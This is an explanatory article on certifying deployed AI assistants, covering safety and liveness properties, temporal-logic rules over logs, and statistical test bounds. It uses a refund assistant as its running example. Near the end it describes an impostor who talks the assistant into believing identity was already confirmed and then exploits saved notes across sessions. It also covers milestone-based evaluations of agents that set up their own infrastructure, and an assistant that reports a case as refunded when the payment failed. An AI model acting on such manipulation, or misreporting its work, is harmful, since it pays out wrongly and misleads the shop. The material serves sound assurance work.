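# Certifying Deployed AI Assistants: Safety Within a Fixed Time and Eventual Task Completion

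## What the two guarantees say

An AI assistant in commercial use is usually a language model plus ordinary software that turns the model's outputs into actions, such as looking up an order or paying out money. An output that requests an action is called a tool call. The company that deploys the assistant, or a regulator or customer who has to rely on it, may want a certificate. This is a signed statement that the assistant has some property, and it specifies the period covered, the assumptions made, the risk allowed and the confidence that the evidence supports.

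A certificate can guarantee that nothing bad happens within a fixed time. It can also guarantee that the assistant eventually finishes its task. A log of something bad happening within that time disproves the first guarantee, but no log, however long, can disprove the second, because the assistant might still finish after the log ends.

For example, a customer-service assistant for an online shop must never issue a refund before checking the customer's identity, and it should close every case correctly. Each session (one conversation with one customer) has at most 50 tool calls. The certificate covers 1,000 sessions in 30 days, so it covers at most 50,000 tool calls.

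A *run* is one sequence of states and actions of the assistant and its surroundings, which may stop or continue forever. For the refund assistant, it is convenient to count each tool call as one step and to include in the state after each step everything the guarantees depend on, such as whether an identity check has succeeded, whether money has gone out and whether the case is still open. A *bad state* is a situation that the certificate rules out, and it must be defined in terms of observable events. Here, it is a refund in the payment log with no successful identity check before it. Such definitions take more care to write for a real assistant. The *horizon* is the number of steps, sessions or days that a guarantee covers.

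*Bounded-time safety* means that no run reaches a bad state within the horizon. *Eventual success* means that the assistant eventually finishes the task correctly, with no limit on how long it takes. A *deadline guarantee* means that the assistant finishes the task correctly within a stated number of steps or amount of time.

### Safety properties and liveness properties

The distinction comes from Lamport's *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (1977), which divides what a programmer has to prove about programs that run several processes at once into two types of property. Safety means that something will not happen, and liveness means that something must happen. In Lamport's examples, it is a safety property that a program given correct input never stops with the wrong output, and a liveness property that the program does stop. A program that loops forever and outputs nothing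 has the safety property but is useless. Similarly, a refund assistant that answers every customer with "please hold" and never calls a tool will never pay the wrong person, but it is useless too.

Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, made the two words exact. They treat every run as an infinite sequence of states, and where a run stops they repeat its last state forever. A property is then just a set of such sequences, namely the ones that satisfy it, and a program has the property if every run it can produce lies in the set. Write $P$ for the property, $\sigma$ for a run and $\sigma_i$ for its first $i$ states. $P$ is a safety property when

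$$\forall \sigma \notin P \;\; \exists i \;\; \forall \beta : \;\; \sigma_i\beta \notin P$$

If a run violates $P$, then it reaches a point after which no continuation $\beta$ can repair the violation. The refund rule fits this definition because once money has gone out without an identity check, a check five minutes later does not change the fact that the refund came first.

$P$ is a liveness property when, for finite beginnings $\alpha$,

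$$\forall \alpha \;\; \exists \beta : \;\; \alpha\beta \in P$$

Whatever has happened so far, there is some way to continue that satisfies $P$. An assistant that has failed to close a case in 49 tool calls could still close it on the next one, and the same would be true after 49,000 if the software allowed that many. This is a weak requirement, because the continuation $\beta$ can be any sequence of states, including one that this particular assistant would never produce.

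Many useful promises combine safety and liveness, and Alpern and Schneider proved that every property $P$ is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. The safety half is the smallest safety property that contains $P$. The liveness half admits every run except those that satisfy the safety half but fall outside $P$. For example, if closing a case is final, the safety half of "the assistant closes the case correctly" is "the assistant never closes the case wrongly". The only runs that satisfy this half but break the promise are those in which the case stays open forever, so the liveness half is "the case eventually closes, correctly or not". If staff can reopen a wrongly closed case, the mistake can still be corrected, so the whole promise is a liveness property. A certifier therefore has to know whether closing is final before classifying the promise.

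Temporal logic, a notation for statements about runs, has an operator for each idea. $\Box p$, read "always $p$", means that $p$ holds in the present state and in every later one. $\Diamond p$, read "eventually $p$", means that $p$ holds in the present state or in some later one. Many authors write G for $\Box$ and F for $\Diamond$. Either operator can be defined from the other, since "eventually $p$" means "$p$ is not always false", or $\Diamond p = \neg\Box\neg p$. For the refund assistant, the two guarantees are $\Box\neg\mathit{bad}$ and $\Diamond\mathit{closed}$, where *closed* means correctly closed. A subscript can specify a horizon, so $\Box_{\le T}$ means "at every step up to $T$" and $\Diamond_{\le T}$ means "at some step up to $T$".

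### What a finite record can settle

Anyone who watches a run sees only a beginning of it. Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor (2026), in *The Infinite, in Finite Time*, call such a beginning definitive for a property if it settles whether the run has that property, however the run continues. Anyone can apply this test to the four promises a certifier is most likely to consider.

| Promise about one run | In symbols | Can a finite record confirm it? | Can a finite record refute it? |
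|---|---|---|---|
| Never bad within $T$ steps | $\Box_{\le T}\neg\mathit{bad}$ | Yes, after $T$ steps without a bad state | Yes, at the first bad state up to step $T$ |
| Never bad at all | $\Box\neg\mathit{bad}$ | No, a bad state may still come | Yes, at the first bad state |
| Finished within $T$ steps | $\Diamond_{\le T}\mathit{closed}$ | Yes, when the case closes in time | Yes, at step $T$ if the case is still open |
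| Finished eventually | $\Diamond\mathit{closed}$ | Yes, when the case closes | No, the case may still close |

The two promises with a $T$ in them cover only a fixed number of steps, so $T$ steps are enough to confirm or refute either one. Without the $T$, a finite part of the run can only refute "always $p$" and can only confirm "eventually $p$". *Runtime Verification* (Bollig, 2026), a set of lecture notes on checking systems while they run, classifies the basic formulas in the same way. "Always $p$" is a safety property. "Eventually $p$" is a co-safety property, which means that whenever it holds, a finite part of the run is enough to show it. "$p$ at the next step", the simplest promise with a fixed horizon, is both.

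Joining the two open-ended promises gives $\Box\neg\mathit{bad} \wedge \Diamond\mathit{closed}$, which is roughly what a shop owner would ask for. *An Operational Guide to Monitorability* uses a formula of this shape, "failure never occurs and eventually success is reached", to show that researchers disagree about which properties a monitor can usefully watch. The formula qualifies under one established definition but not under several others. The difficulty, as the table shows, is that a bad state refutes the joint promise, but closing the case does not confirm it, because a bad state could come afterwards. A case that stays open without a bad state does not refute the promise either.

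The table describes a single run, but a certificate has to cover the whole assistant. By Alpern and Schneider's definition, the assistant has a property only if every run it can produce has it. One unverified refund therefore refutes the safety claim, while 1,000 clean sessions don't prove it, because they leave other possible runs untested. Lamport observed that multiprocess programs have too many possible execution sequences to test exhaustively, and an assistant that takes free text from customers has many more. A sample of unfinished runs can't refute eventual success, because no single unfinished run can.

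The verdicts also assume that the observer treats the system as a black box that could do anything next, which Bollig lists among the standard assumptions of the field. Knowledge of the system changes the verdicts. In one of Bollig's examples, a system repeats the same event for a while, produces either a success or an error exactly once, and then repeats the original event forever. An observer who knows this and sees the success knows that no error will ever come, so a finite record can confirm "never an error." Similarly, if the software in a refund session refused all tool calls after the case closed, a log that was clean at closing would stay clean. The certifier would have to establish separately that the software does this, because the log does not contain that information.

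### A deadline turns eventual success into a safety property

In the table, "finished within $T$ steps" is a safety property by Alpern and Schneider's definition because it can fail visibly. If the case is still open at step $T$, nothing that happens later can make it finish on time. The time limit also means it is no longer a liveness property, since a run that is unfinished after $T$ steps has no continuation that satisfies it.

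Response, the requirement that something good eventually happens, is a classical liveness property. In *Sooner Is Safer Than Later*, Henzinger (1992) observed that bounded response, which requires the good thing to happen within a certain amount of time, has many of the characteristics of safety. He attributed this to time always moving forward, and so defined safety and liveness relative to a condition such as the progress of time.

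In practice, a deadline counted in tool calls needs a time-out, so that a hung session counts as a stopped one. Suppose a refund case must be closed within 50 tool calls, and the order database hangs on the 17th. No further calls happen, so the record stays at 17 entries and the deadline is neither met nor missed, however long the customer waits. A ten-minute deadline doesn't have this problem, because time passes even when the database hangs.

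There is also a choice in how to count stopped sessions. Alpern and Schneider repeat the last state forever, so a session that stops at call 5 with the case open is still open at step 50 and has missed its deadline. Geatti, Pessotto and Tonetta (2025), in *Safety and Liveness on Finite Words*, instead treat finite runs as complete, and found that some formulas then change class. In their setting, a property is a safety property if and only if every beginning of an acceptable run is also an acceptable run. The refund deadline is not a safety property by this definition, because a session that closes its case at call 12 is acceptable but the same session cut off at call 5 is not. "Never bad within 50 steps" is a safety property, because cutting a clean session short leaves it clean. The two readings differ only in whether an early stop counts as an immediate failure or as a run that could have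 continued. A certificate with a cap of 50 tool calls should specify which reading it uses.

If a case cannot carry over into a new session, the cap makes "closes eventually" mean the same thing as "closes within 50 tool calls", so the company has a deadline guarantee even if it didn't mean to offer one. Eventual success is a separate promise only where work can continue beyond any stated limit. Proving it still has some use there because it rules out the worst case, a task that never finishes and so misses every deadline. It may also be easier than proving that the task finishes by a particular time.

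### One task and an endless stream of requests

A service that keeps accepting customers needs to promise that every case that comes in eventually closes, not just that one particular case does. This promise is written $\Box(\mathit{request} \rightarrow \Diamond\mathit{answer})$. Alpern and Schneider call it guaranteed service and classify it as a liveness property, so a finite record cannot refute it. A finite record cannot confirm it either, so it provides weaker evidence about this promise than about anything in the table.

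Amjad and colleagues argue that no finite record, however long or good, can settle whether the promise is true. Any such record could be followed by endless requests with no answers, which would make the promise false, or by answers forever, which would make it true. A run-time monitor for this formula would therefore never reach a verdict, even after a month of perfect service.

Fixing the number of requests makes it possible to confirm a promise of eventual completion. "Each of these 1,000 cases eventually closes" is confirmed once all 1,000 have closed correctly, though no finite record can refute it. Adding a deadline to each answer, while leaving the number of requests unlimited, makes it possible to refute the promise instead. "Every request gets an answer within ten minutes" is then a safety property that a single late answer refutes and no finite record confirms. If a certificate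 limits both the number of cases and the time for each, a finite record can settle the promise either way, which is a good reason to include both limits.

### Adding probability

So far, a single bad state has been enough to break a guarantee. People who work with language models don't expect perfection, so a certificate will more often bound the probability of a bad state. The time horizon then matters a lot.

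Suppose that each step has a 0.001 chance of reaching a bad state, whatever has happened before. The chance of no bad state in $n$ steps is then $0.999^n$, which tends to zero as $n$ grows. It is about 90% over 100 steps and about 37% over 1,000. One refund session of 50 tool calls would have about a 95% chance of no bad state, but the certificate covers up to 50,000 calls. At full use, the chance of no bad state is around $2 \times 10^{-22}$, and the shop should expect about 50 bad states in the month. To have a 95% chance of none, the assistant would need a risk per call of roughly one in a million.

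Suppose an assistant can keep retrying a task, and each attempt independently succeeds with probability 0.3. The probability that it has finished after $n$ attempts is $1 - 0.7^n$, which is 83% after 5 attempts, 97% after 10, and approaches 100% as $n$ grows. Running longer therefore makes eventual completion almost certain, even though it makes avoiding every bad state almost impossible.

Both guarantees use the same calculation, in which an event has a fixed chance of occurring at each opportunity and so occurs given enough opportunities. For the safety guarantee the event is a bad state, and for the completion guarantee it is success. If each attempt takes five tool calls, a session that uses all 50 of its calls makes ten attempts, which gives it a 97% chance of finishing the task but also about a 5% chance of reaching a bad state. Raising the cap on calls would increase both chances.

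The contrast depends on assumptions that are more open to doubt than the arithmetic. The chance of a clean run tends to zero if the risk at each step, given a clean run so far, never drops below some fixed positive number. This condition can fail because the risk is zero. For example, if the software around the model blocks, without error, every refund that has no identity check on file, the risk of that particular bad state is zero over any horizon. The risk might also shrink. If it is 0.001 at the first step and halves at each step after that, the risks add up to 0.002, and the chance that no bad state ever occurs is at least 99.8%. There is no particular reason to expect a deployed assistant to improve like that, but requiring that a bad state never occur does not by itself make the chance of a clean run tend to zero.

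For completion, the corresponding assumption is that each new attempt has at least some fixed positive chance of success, however many attempts have failed. This seems more doubtful for language models, since an assistant that has failed at a case may well try the same thing again. Suppose that 5% of refund cases are impossible because the order record is missing, and that the other 95% behave as above. The first attempt now succeeds 28.5% of the time, which would be hard to distinguish from 30% in a small test. The chance of having finished is about 92% after ten attempts and never exceeds 95%, however many more the assistant makes. Completion is also not guaranteed if the chance of success falls too quickly from one attempt to the next. If it starts at 0.3 and halves with every attempt, the assistant eventually finishes only about 49% of its cases.

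Even when the probability of finishing tends to one, this is slightly weaker than $\Diamond\mathit{closed}$, because a run of endless failures is still possible and the formula is false on that run. Such a run has probability zero, which most certifiers could accept.

Testing means running the assistant many times and counting how often a given event occurs. Formal verification means proving mathematically that every run of a model of the system satisfies a given property. One method is model checking, which Bollig describes as exploring the model's full state space in advance. In certification, an argument is a structured written case, based on the tests, proofs and assumptions together, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

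## Writing down what is to be certified

A certifier first has to write the promise precisely enough that two people reading the same log would agree on whether the assistant kept it. "The assistant handles refunds safely" can't be tested or proved, because it doesn't specify which logs would show a failure. A completed certificate for the refund assistant might look like the one below. Its figures for risk, completion and confidence are only examples, and the shop would have to choose its own.

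| Field | Entry for the refund assistant |
|---|---|
| System version and permitted tools | The tested versions of the model, its instructions and the wrapper; tools to look up orders, check identity, issue refunds, close cases and hand over to staff |
| Bad state | A refund in the payment log with no earlier successful identity check for the same customer in the same session |
| Success condition | The case is closed for good, and the payment log shows exactly what the refund policy makes due |
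| Horizon and its unit | 1,000 sessions or 30 days, whichever ends first; at most 50 tool calls and ten minutes per session |
| Assumptions about users and tools | The logs are complete; the identity service does not pass impostors; for completion only, customers reply and the order database responds |
| Allowed risk | At most a 5% chance of any bad state in the whole period; at least a 90% chance that a case closes correctly by the deadline |
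| Confidence | 95% for each of the two figures |
| Expiry | The end of the horizon, or any change to the first field |

The first field includes the model, the *wrapper* (the ordinary software around the model) and the list of tools. Changing the wrapper can alter the assistant's behaviour as much as changing the model. The list of tools limits what can go wrong. If someone later adds a tool that issues vouchers, the assistant could give vouchers away without any refund appearing in the payment log, and the definition of the bad state would not cover this loss.

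The two promises need different assumptions. For safety, the shop should assume as little as possible about customers, since some of them will lie about who they are or try to talk the assistant out of the check. It must still assume that the identity service works, because this definition doesn't count a refund to an impostor who passed the check as a bad state. Completion depends more on things outside the assistant, since even a good assistant can't close the case correctly if the customer leaves halfway through. People should be able to check each assumption in a log or by a separate audit. Otherwise, the company could explain away any failure.

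Risk and confidence are easy to confuse. The allowed risk is a limit on the assistant's real risk, and the confidence is how strongly the tests must support the claim that the assistant meets that limit. If the allowed risk is 5% and the confidence is 95%, an assistant whose real risk was above 5% would have had at most a 5% chance of passing the tests. Both numbers affect how many test sessions the certifier needs.

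### From a sentence to a rule over the log

"Never refund before checking identity" leaves several questions open. Suppose the log shows an identity check at call 3, which returns "no match", and a refund at call 6. The assistant did check before it paid, so a rule that looked only for a call to the identity tool would pass this session. A rule that looked for any successful check would also pass a session in which the assistant verified one customer and then refunded another. The rule therefore has to use the result of the check and match the customer:

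$$\forall c\;\forall j:\;\; \mathit{refund}(c,j) \;\rightarrow\; \exists i<j:\;\mathit{check\_ok}(c,i)$$

In words, whenever the log has a refund to customer $c$ at position $j$, it has a successful check of $c$ at an earlier position $i$ in the same session. This can be written more briefly if the software keeps a flag $\mathit{checked}_c$ that starts as false and turns true after a successful check of $c$. The rule is then $\Box(\mathit{refund}_c \rightarrow \mathit{checked}_c)$, where the flag is read just before the refund. The checks and payments may be in separate logs, so the certifier also needs a common clock or sequence number to tell which came first.

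"Close every case" has an eventual version and a deadline version:

$$\Box(\mathit{open}_c \rightarrow \Diamond\,\mathit{closed}_c) \qquad\qquad \Box(\mathit{open}_c \rightarrow \Diamond_{\le 50}\,\mathit{closed}_c)$$

Here $c$ is a case, and the 50 steps start when the case opens. The eventual version adds something only if a case can continue in a later session, for instance when the customer comes back the next day with an order number. The deadline version also needs the ten-minute time-out.

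Most of the difficulty is in defining *closed*. In the example certificate, handing a case over to staff doesn't count as closing it, because otherwise an assistant could get a perfect record by handing over every case. Whoever writes the certificate also has to specify who determines what refund is due under the policy. The shop can build test cases around known answers, but in deployment a person may have to review a sample of cases.

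### Runs that stop

Sessions end, but standard temporal logic describes infinite runs. A certifier can repeat the last state of each log forever, as Alpern and Schneider do, or use LTLf, a version of the logic for finite runs in which "eventually" means "before the run ends". The certifier can then check whether each request in a finished session got an answer, which would be impossible to establish from a finite record of an endless service.

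A formula can mean different things on endless and finite runs. On an endless run, $\Box\Diamond p$ means that $p$ holds infinitely often. On a finite run, as Geatti and colleagues point out, it means only that $p$ holds at the last step. Suppose the shop wants the assistant to keep returning to a state with no refund pending. If a certifier applied the textbook formula for this to session logs, a session could pass with refunds pending at every step except the last.

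The end of a log also causes trouble for rules about the next step. Suppose a receipt must follow every refund at the next step, and a session stops straight after a refund. The session breaks the rule under the ordinary "next" operator, because there is no next step, but passes under "weak next", which applies only if a next step exists. Geatti and colleagues proved that such a rule, written with the ordinary operator, is a safety property on endless runs but not on finite ones, since the receipt could still have come if the session had continued. With weak next, the rule is a safety property on finite runs too. For receipts, the shop probably wants the ordinary operator, applied only to finished sessions.

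Completion must be judged only on finished sessions. A checking tool might treat every partial log as a run, since the assistant can produce it. Geatti and colleagues showed that no system described this way can satisfy $\Diamond\mathit{closed}$, because its runs include the empty log, in which nothing has closed. Leaving out the empty log hardly helps, because the promise would then hold only if the case were already closed at the first step. The certifier can avoid this problem by having the software log an end-of-session event and judging completion only on logs that contain one. A time-out must log that event too, or hung sessions would be left out of the count and the assistant would look better than it is. The refund rule doesn't need this precaution, because a partial log is enough to show a violation.

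### Thirty properties for agent systems

Some more complicated assistants have a main agent that splits a request into sub-tasks and passes them to tools or other agents. For such systems, *Formalizing the Safety, Security, and Functional Properties of Agentic AI Systems* (Allegrini, Shreekumar and Celik, 2025) lists 30 properties in temporal logic, based on two models.

The host-agent model describes the main agent. Its parts include a registry of available tools and agents, an orchestrator that divides up the work, and a communication layer that makes the calls. A language model arranges the sub-tasks in a graph whose arrows show which ones must finish before others can start. The task-lifecycle model follows a single sub-task from CREATED through states such as READY and IN PROGRESS to COMPLETED. If something goes wrong, the sub-task enters FAILED, from which it may go to a retry or a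 fallback. It can also end in ERROR or CANCELED.

Of the 30 properties, 16 are about the host agent and 14 are about the life of a sub-task. Across both groups, 12 are liveness properties, 10 are safety properties, and the other 8 cover matters such as fairness and which states the system can reach. In the formulas, AG means "at every point of every possible run", AF means "eventually, on every run from here", and EF means "eventually, on at least one run from here".

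One of the safety properties is that the host agent starts a sub-task only when everything it depends on is complete. In slightly simplified notation, for each sub-task $i$,

$$\mathrm{AG}\bigl(\mathit{invoke}(i) \rightarrow \forall p \in \mathit{parents}(i):\ \mathit{Completed}(p)\bigr)$$

If the identity check is a parent of the refund, this property is close to the shop's rule. A run in which the refund starts while the check is still in progress breaks the property at that step, and nothing later in the run can repair it. But if the language model leaves out the arrow from the check to the refund, the refund has no parents, so the formula holds even when no check takes place. A check that runs without error and returns "no match" could also count as "completed", so the certificate would have to require a successful result as well.

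A liveness property from the second list is that every sub-task eventually terminates:

$$\mathrm{AG}\bigl(\mathit{state}=\text{CREATED} \rightarrow \mathrm{AF}\ \mathit{state}\in\{\text{COMPLETED},\text{ERROR},\text{CANCELED}\}\bigr)$$

A system could violate this property if, for example, the payment service is down and the refund sub-task keeps failing and retrying forever. The model's transition rules permit each of these steps, so something else, such as a limit on retries, has to end the loop. Even with such a limit, the property does not guarantee that the refund eventually succeeds, because a refund that ends in ERROR also satisfies it. Certifying completion would require a property that only COMPLETED satisfies, under assumptions that rule out cancellation and permanent failure.

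Allegrini and colleagues define these properties but don't verify them on a running system. Their case study only explains how the properties would restrict an attacker at four points in the architecture. They assume that the module that vets outside tools and agents works correctly, and they leave deriving models from real code and checking them for violations to future work. Two of the 30 properties require outside agents and tool servers to always respond eventually, which the host agent can't ensure by itself, so in a certificate these two would belong under assumptions.

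### When the formula means something else

One of the 30 properties also has a formula that doesn't match its description. The description requires that a reply from the host agent be "always possible". The formula, $\mathrm{EF}\,\mathit{Resp}$, requires only that at least one possible run from the start leads to a reply, so an assistant that sometimes gets stuck beyond recovery would satisfy it. The formula for "always possible" is $\mathrm{AG}\,\mathrm{EF}\,\mathit{Resp}$, which requires that a reply can still be reached from every reachable state.

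People increasingly use language models for this kind of translation. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies and concludes that specification is the bottleneck in making agents safe. As evidence, it reports that on one benchmark only 24.8% to 34.2% of language-model translations into a planning language had the right meaning. It also cautions that most of the field's main claims rest on one or two studies in narrow domains, and of the nine claims it grades, it gives seven the lowest rating for certainty.

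The two percentages match the results in *Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, 2024), which gave models an English description of a puzzle and asked for the same puzzle in PDDL, a formal language that planning software can read. The puzzles were about stacking blocks, carrying balls between rooms and painting floor tiles. Because the same puzzle can be written correctly in many ways, the grading algorithm turned each answer and a reference answer into graphs, filled in facts that the goal left implicit, and tested whether the two graphs matched.

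The lower figure is for GPT-4o, which had no training on the task and was among the best of the untrained models. The higher one, 34.2%, is for Gemma 2 27B, an open model, after training on the task, and was the highest score in the study. The two figures therefore don't show the range for a typical model. Many of the errors were of one kind, in which the model added object types that the puzzle's rules didn't use, probably because it had often seen versions that did. For these reasons, and because the models date from 2024, the percentages are a poor guide to how often a current model would get a refund rule wrong.

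The more useful result for a certifier is the gap between valid and correct answers. Planning software could read 96.1% of GPT-4o's answers and solve 94.4% of them, but about 70% of all its answers were solvable puzzles that didn't match the description. A wrong refund rule could pass in the same way, since a monitor will run any well-formed rule.

Zuo and colleagues could spot these errors because they had reference answers. A shop formalizing its own policy has no reference answers, but it can translate the policy twice and compare the results. *MANTRA* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) automates this comparison for written staff manuals. A language model uses one part of a manual to write a test scenario and a list of checks on the tool calls an agent makes in that scenario. Separately, the model writes down what must be true before each tool is used and what changes afterwards. A solver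 then searches for a sequence of up to 16 tool calls that passes the checks but breaks one of these preconditions.

In the paper's worked example, an agent has to supply a monitor from a warehouse. The first version of the checks required the agent to look at the inventory and assign someone to fetch the monitor, but didn't specify the order. The solver produced a run that made the two calls in the wrong order, passing the checks but breaking a precondition, so the system added the missing rule. The same search would catch a refund specification that required an identity check and a refund but didn't specify which comes first. A second search looks for checks that are too strict, meaning they reject a sequence that the preconditions and all the other checks allow. A language model decides what to repair, and unresolved cases go to a person.

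This produced 285 usable test cases in six domains, out of 703 generated. For a retail customer-service policy of 1,158 words, it kept 44 of 75. Anand and colleagues read the cases that had passed automatically, removed 12, and found none in which the model had made the same mistake in both translations. This is encouraging, but GPT 5.4 wrote both translations, and if it misread the manual the same way twice, the solver would miss the error. The search also stops at 16 calls, while a refund session can have 50, and Anand and colleagues say that errors beyond the limit may go undetected. They don't claim that the method certifies compliance with the whole manual. A shop could reduce the risk of a shared misreading by having a person who knows the policy write one of the translations.

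### Faults in a finished specification

A rule can be true because nothing ever triggers it. The refund rule holds in every session without a refund, which is right for a safety rule because no money went to the wrong person. But if the rule is written for calls to a tool named "issue refund" and the payment system records them as "balance adjustment", it will hold in every session whatever the assistant does. A certifier can guard against this by counting how often the trigger occurred and by checking that a short made-up log in which the refund comes first violates the rule.

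Anand and colleagues have separate operators for the two readings. One requires that a refund, if there is one, come after a check. The other requires both events to occur, in that order. This stricter reading would be wrong for the shop's safety rule, because it would fail every session in which no refund was due. It suits a test case in which the assistant should pay the customer a refund.

Another fault is a success condition that accepts a false report of completion. Suppose *closed* means that the assistant has marked the case as "refunded". If the payment failed and the assistant didn't notice, the case counts as a success although the customer hasn't received the money. Missing or incorrect actions are common in practice. When Anand and colleagues ran six models on their test cases, 76% of the 10,895 failed checks came from required tool calls that the agent had not made or had made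 with the wrong details. The success condition should therefore use the payment log rather than the assistant's report.

The payment log can't replace the safety rule, though. If the assistant skips the identity check and the customer happens to be genuine, the right person gets the right amount and the final records look correct. Anand and colleagues make this criticism of benchmarks that check only a database's final state. Dantas and colleagues avoid the problem by measuring the *safe success rate*, the share of tasks that the agent completes correctly without breaking the safety rule.

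The last fault is to state a horizon per session and then use the result for a claim about the month. If each session has a 0.1% risk of an unverified refund, the chance of at least one over 1,000 independent sessions is 63%. To keep the risk for the whole month at 5%, the shop needs a risk of about 0.005% per session, or one in 20,000. This per-session limit is enough even if the sessions are not independent, because the chance that at least one goes wrong is never more than the sum of the separate risks. Some bad states also cannot be detected from a single session. If two sessions each refund the same order after a proper identity check, both logs satisfy the rule, so detecting the double payment requires a rule that covers the whole month.

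## Testing whether a bad state is reached within a fixed time

A certifier can tell from a finished log whether a session contained an unverified refund, and so can run many test sessions and count those that did. But the certificate is about the risk in future sessions, and the count is only indirect evidence of that risk.

### What a clean record supports

Suppose that every session independently has the same risk $p$ of a bad state. The chance that $n$ sessions are all clean is then $(1-p)^n$. If the risk were 1%, a run of 300 clean sessions would happen only about 5% of the time, so a certifier who sees 300 clean sessions has some reason to think that the risk is below 1%. The 95% upper limit is the risk at which a clean record would have exactly a 5% chance:

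$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The probability that the assistant is safe also depends on what the certifier believed before the test, so 95% confidence does not mean a 95% chance that the assistant is safe.

After 3,000 clean sessions, the limit is about 0.1% per session, which, as calculated earlier, still allows a 63% chance of at least one unverified refund in 1,000 independent sessions. The 63% is the worst case that the record leaves open, not a forecast. A certifier who initially treated every value of the risk as equally likely would put the chance at about 25%. Both figures are well above the 5% in the example certificate.

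To certify a risk of at most $\varepsilon$ over $m$ independent sessions with 95% confidence, the certifier needs

$$n \;\ge\; m\,\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-\varepsilon)}$$

clean test sessions. For the 1,000 sessions in the certificate, this gives:

| Allowed chance of any bad state in 1,000 sessions | Clean test sessions needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 4,300 |
| 10% | 28,400 |
| 5% | 58,400 |
| 1% | 298,000 |
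| 0.1% | 2,994,000 |

A shop could probably run this many simulated sessions. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes how the bank Nubank tests its customer-service agents before release, using batches of 100 simulated conversations that finish in under ten minutes. At ten minutes a batch, 298,000 sessions would take about three weeks. But the number of tests needed grows in proportion to the number of sessions covered, so a service with a million sessions a month would need 58 million clean tests to support the same 5%.

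Some systems would need an impractical amount of testing. A common target for civil aircraft is at most one catastrophic failure in a billion flying hours, for which the same formula requires three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. In 1993 Littlewood and Strigini, and separately Butler and Finelli, argued that testing can't demonstrate software reliability at this level. An unverified refund is much less serious than a crash, so the shop can set a target that testing can confirm. If it wanted at most one bad refund in a billion sessions, it would need evidence other than testing.

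A test that allows no bad states also fails many good assistants. An assistant ten times safer than the 5% certificate requires still has about a one in four chance of reaching at least one bad state in 58,400 test sessions.

### Records that contain failures

The Clopper–Pearson interval applies the same reasoning to a record with failures. If $x$ of $n$ sessions reached a bad state, the 95% upper limit $\overline{p}$ is the risk at which $x$ or fewer failures would have exactly a 5% chance:

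$$\sum_{k=0}^{x} \binom{n}{k}\, \overline{p}^{\,k} (1-\overline{p})^{n-k} = 0.05$$

When $x = 0$, only the first term remains, and the equation reduces to the one for a clean record. The upper limit is what matters for a certificate, but a certifier who also wants a lower limit replaces 0.05 with 0.025 and solves a second equation, in which $x$ or more failures have a 2.5% chance.

| Failures | Upper limit per session after 3,000 sessions | Chance of a bad state in 1,000 sessions at that limit | Test sessions needed for the 5% certificate |
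|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10% | 63% | 58,400 |
| 1 | 0.16% | 79% | 92,500 |
| 2 | 0.21% | 88% | 122,700 |
| 5 | 0.35% | 97% | 205,000 |

The certifier has to choose a row of the last column before testing. Suppose the shop plans 58,400 sessions, sees one failure, and then extends the test to 92,500 sessions, hoping to see no more. This gives an assistant whose risk is exactly at the limit a second way to pass, which raises its chance of passing from 5% to about 7.6%. If the shop repairs the fault that caused the failure, it has a new version of the system, and the old sessions no longer count.

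### Testing a failure stage by stage

Some bad states occur only after several steps happen in sequence. If a failure takes four steps and each has a one in ten chance, the whole sequence has a one in 10,000 chance, and testing each step separately takes far fewer runs than waiting for the whole sequence.

In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) work out what conclusions such tests support. They study dangerous-capability evaluations, which check whether an AI agent can do tasks it should be unable to do, such as setting up its own infrastructure. Completing the task is therefore the bad state, unlike in the refund example, where the case should close. The evaluator divides the task into ordered milestones and runs the agent several times from a prepared state just before each one. A "clean sheet" is a record in which the agent never passed a milestone.

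A deployed agent may make many attempts, and the risk then depends on what progress a failed attempt erases. Suppose there are $k$ milestones with success probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_k$, and the agent can make up to $B$ attempts, each at a single milestone.

If every failure sends the agent back to the start, it must pass all $k$ milestones in a row. An unbroken series of $k$ attempts can begin at attempt 1, 2, and so on up to $B-k+1$, and each series succeeds with probability $p_1 \cdots p_k$. The chance that at least one succeeds is no more than the sum of the separate chances:

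$$P(\text{completion}) \;\le\; (B-k+1)\; p_1 p_2 \cdots p_k$$

If the agent keeps every milestone it has passed, its $k$ successes can fall anywhere among the $B$ attempts. There are $\binom{B}{k}$ ways to place them, and this far larger number replaces $B-k+1$ in the bound. If checkpoints save progress at only some milestones, the count lies between these two. With $a$ segments, if a failure erases only the progress in the current segment, the count is $\binom{B-k+a}{a}$.

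Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues apply this to a published record of four milestones with ten failed attempts at each. Phuong and colleagues collected the record in 2024 from two early Gemini models, so it serves only as an example and has no bearing on current systems. At 97.5% confidence, the forty failures rule out any set of success chances for the four milestones that would produce such a record less than 2.5% of the time. Among the remaining sets, the product of the four chances is largest when each is $1 - 0.025^{1/40}$, or 8.8%. One unbroken pass through the milestones then has a chance of about one in 16,600. The total chance stays below 1% for up to 166 starting points. The last pass needs three more attempts after its first, so the budget is 169 attempts.

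| What a failure erases | Attempts certified at no more than 1% risk |
|---|---|
| Everything, by the counting bound | 169 |
| Everything, by a computer-assisted bound | 185 |
| Nothing | 10 |

The computer-assisted figure is higher because the counting bound slightly overestimates the risk. The bound allows a pass to begin at every attempt, but a new pass can begin only after the last one has failed. The drop to 10 is the more important result. An agent that keeps its progress needs only four successes in total, and at an 8.8% chance per attempt, eleven attempts raise the risk above 1%.

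The gap widens with larger budgets. To certify at most a 0.01% risk over a million attempts at four milestones, the evaluator needs about 1,200 failed test attempts if failures erase all progress and about 16 million if they erase none. When checkpoints divide a task unevenly, the evaluator should run most tests on the longer segments, because an agent with a large budget will almost certainly get through the short ones.

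The same issue could come up with refunds. An impostor might first persuade the assistant that a colleague has already confirmed the customer's identity, and then get it to request the payment. If the assistant has no memory between sessions, an impostor whose session ends without a refund has to start again. But if it saves notes on each customer, "identity confirmed by phone" could stay in the notes, and the impostor would need only the second step in the next session. Adding memory would then weaken the guarantee that earlier tests support, even if neither step became any easier.

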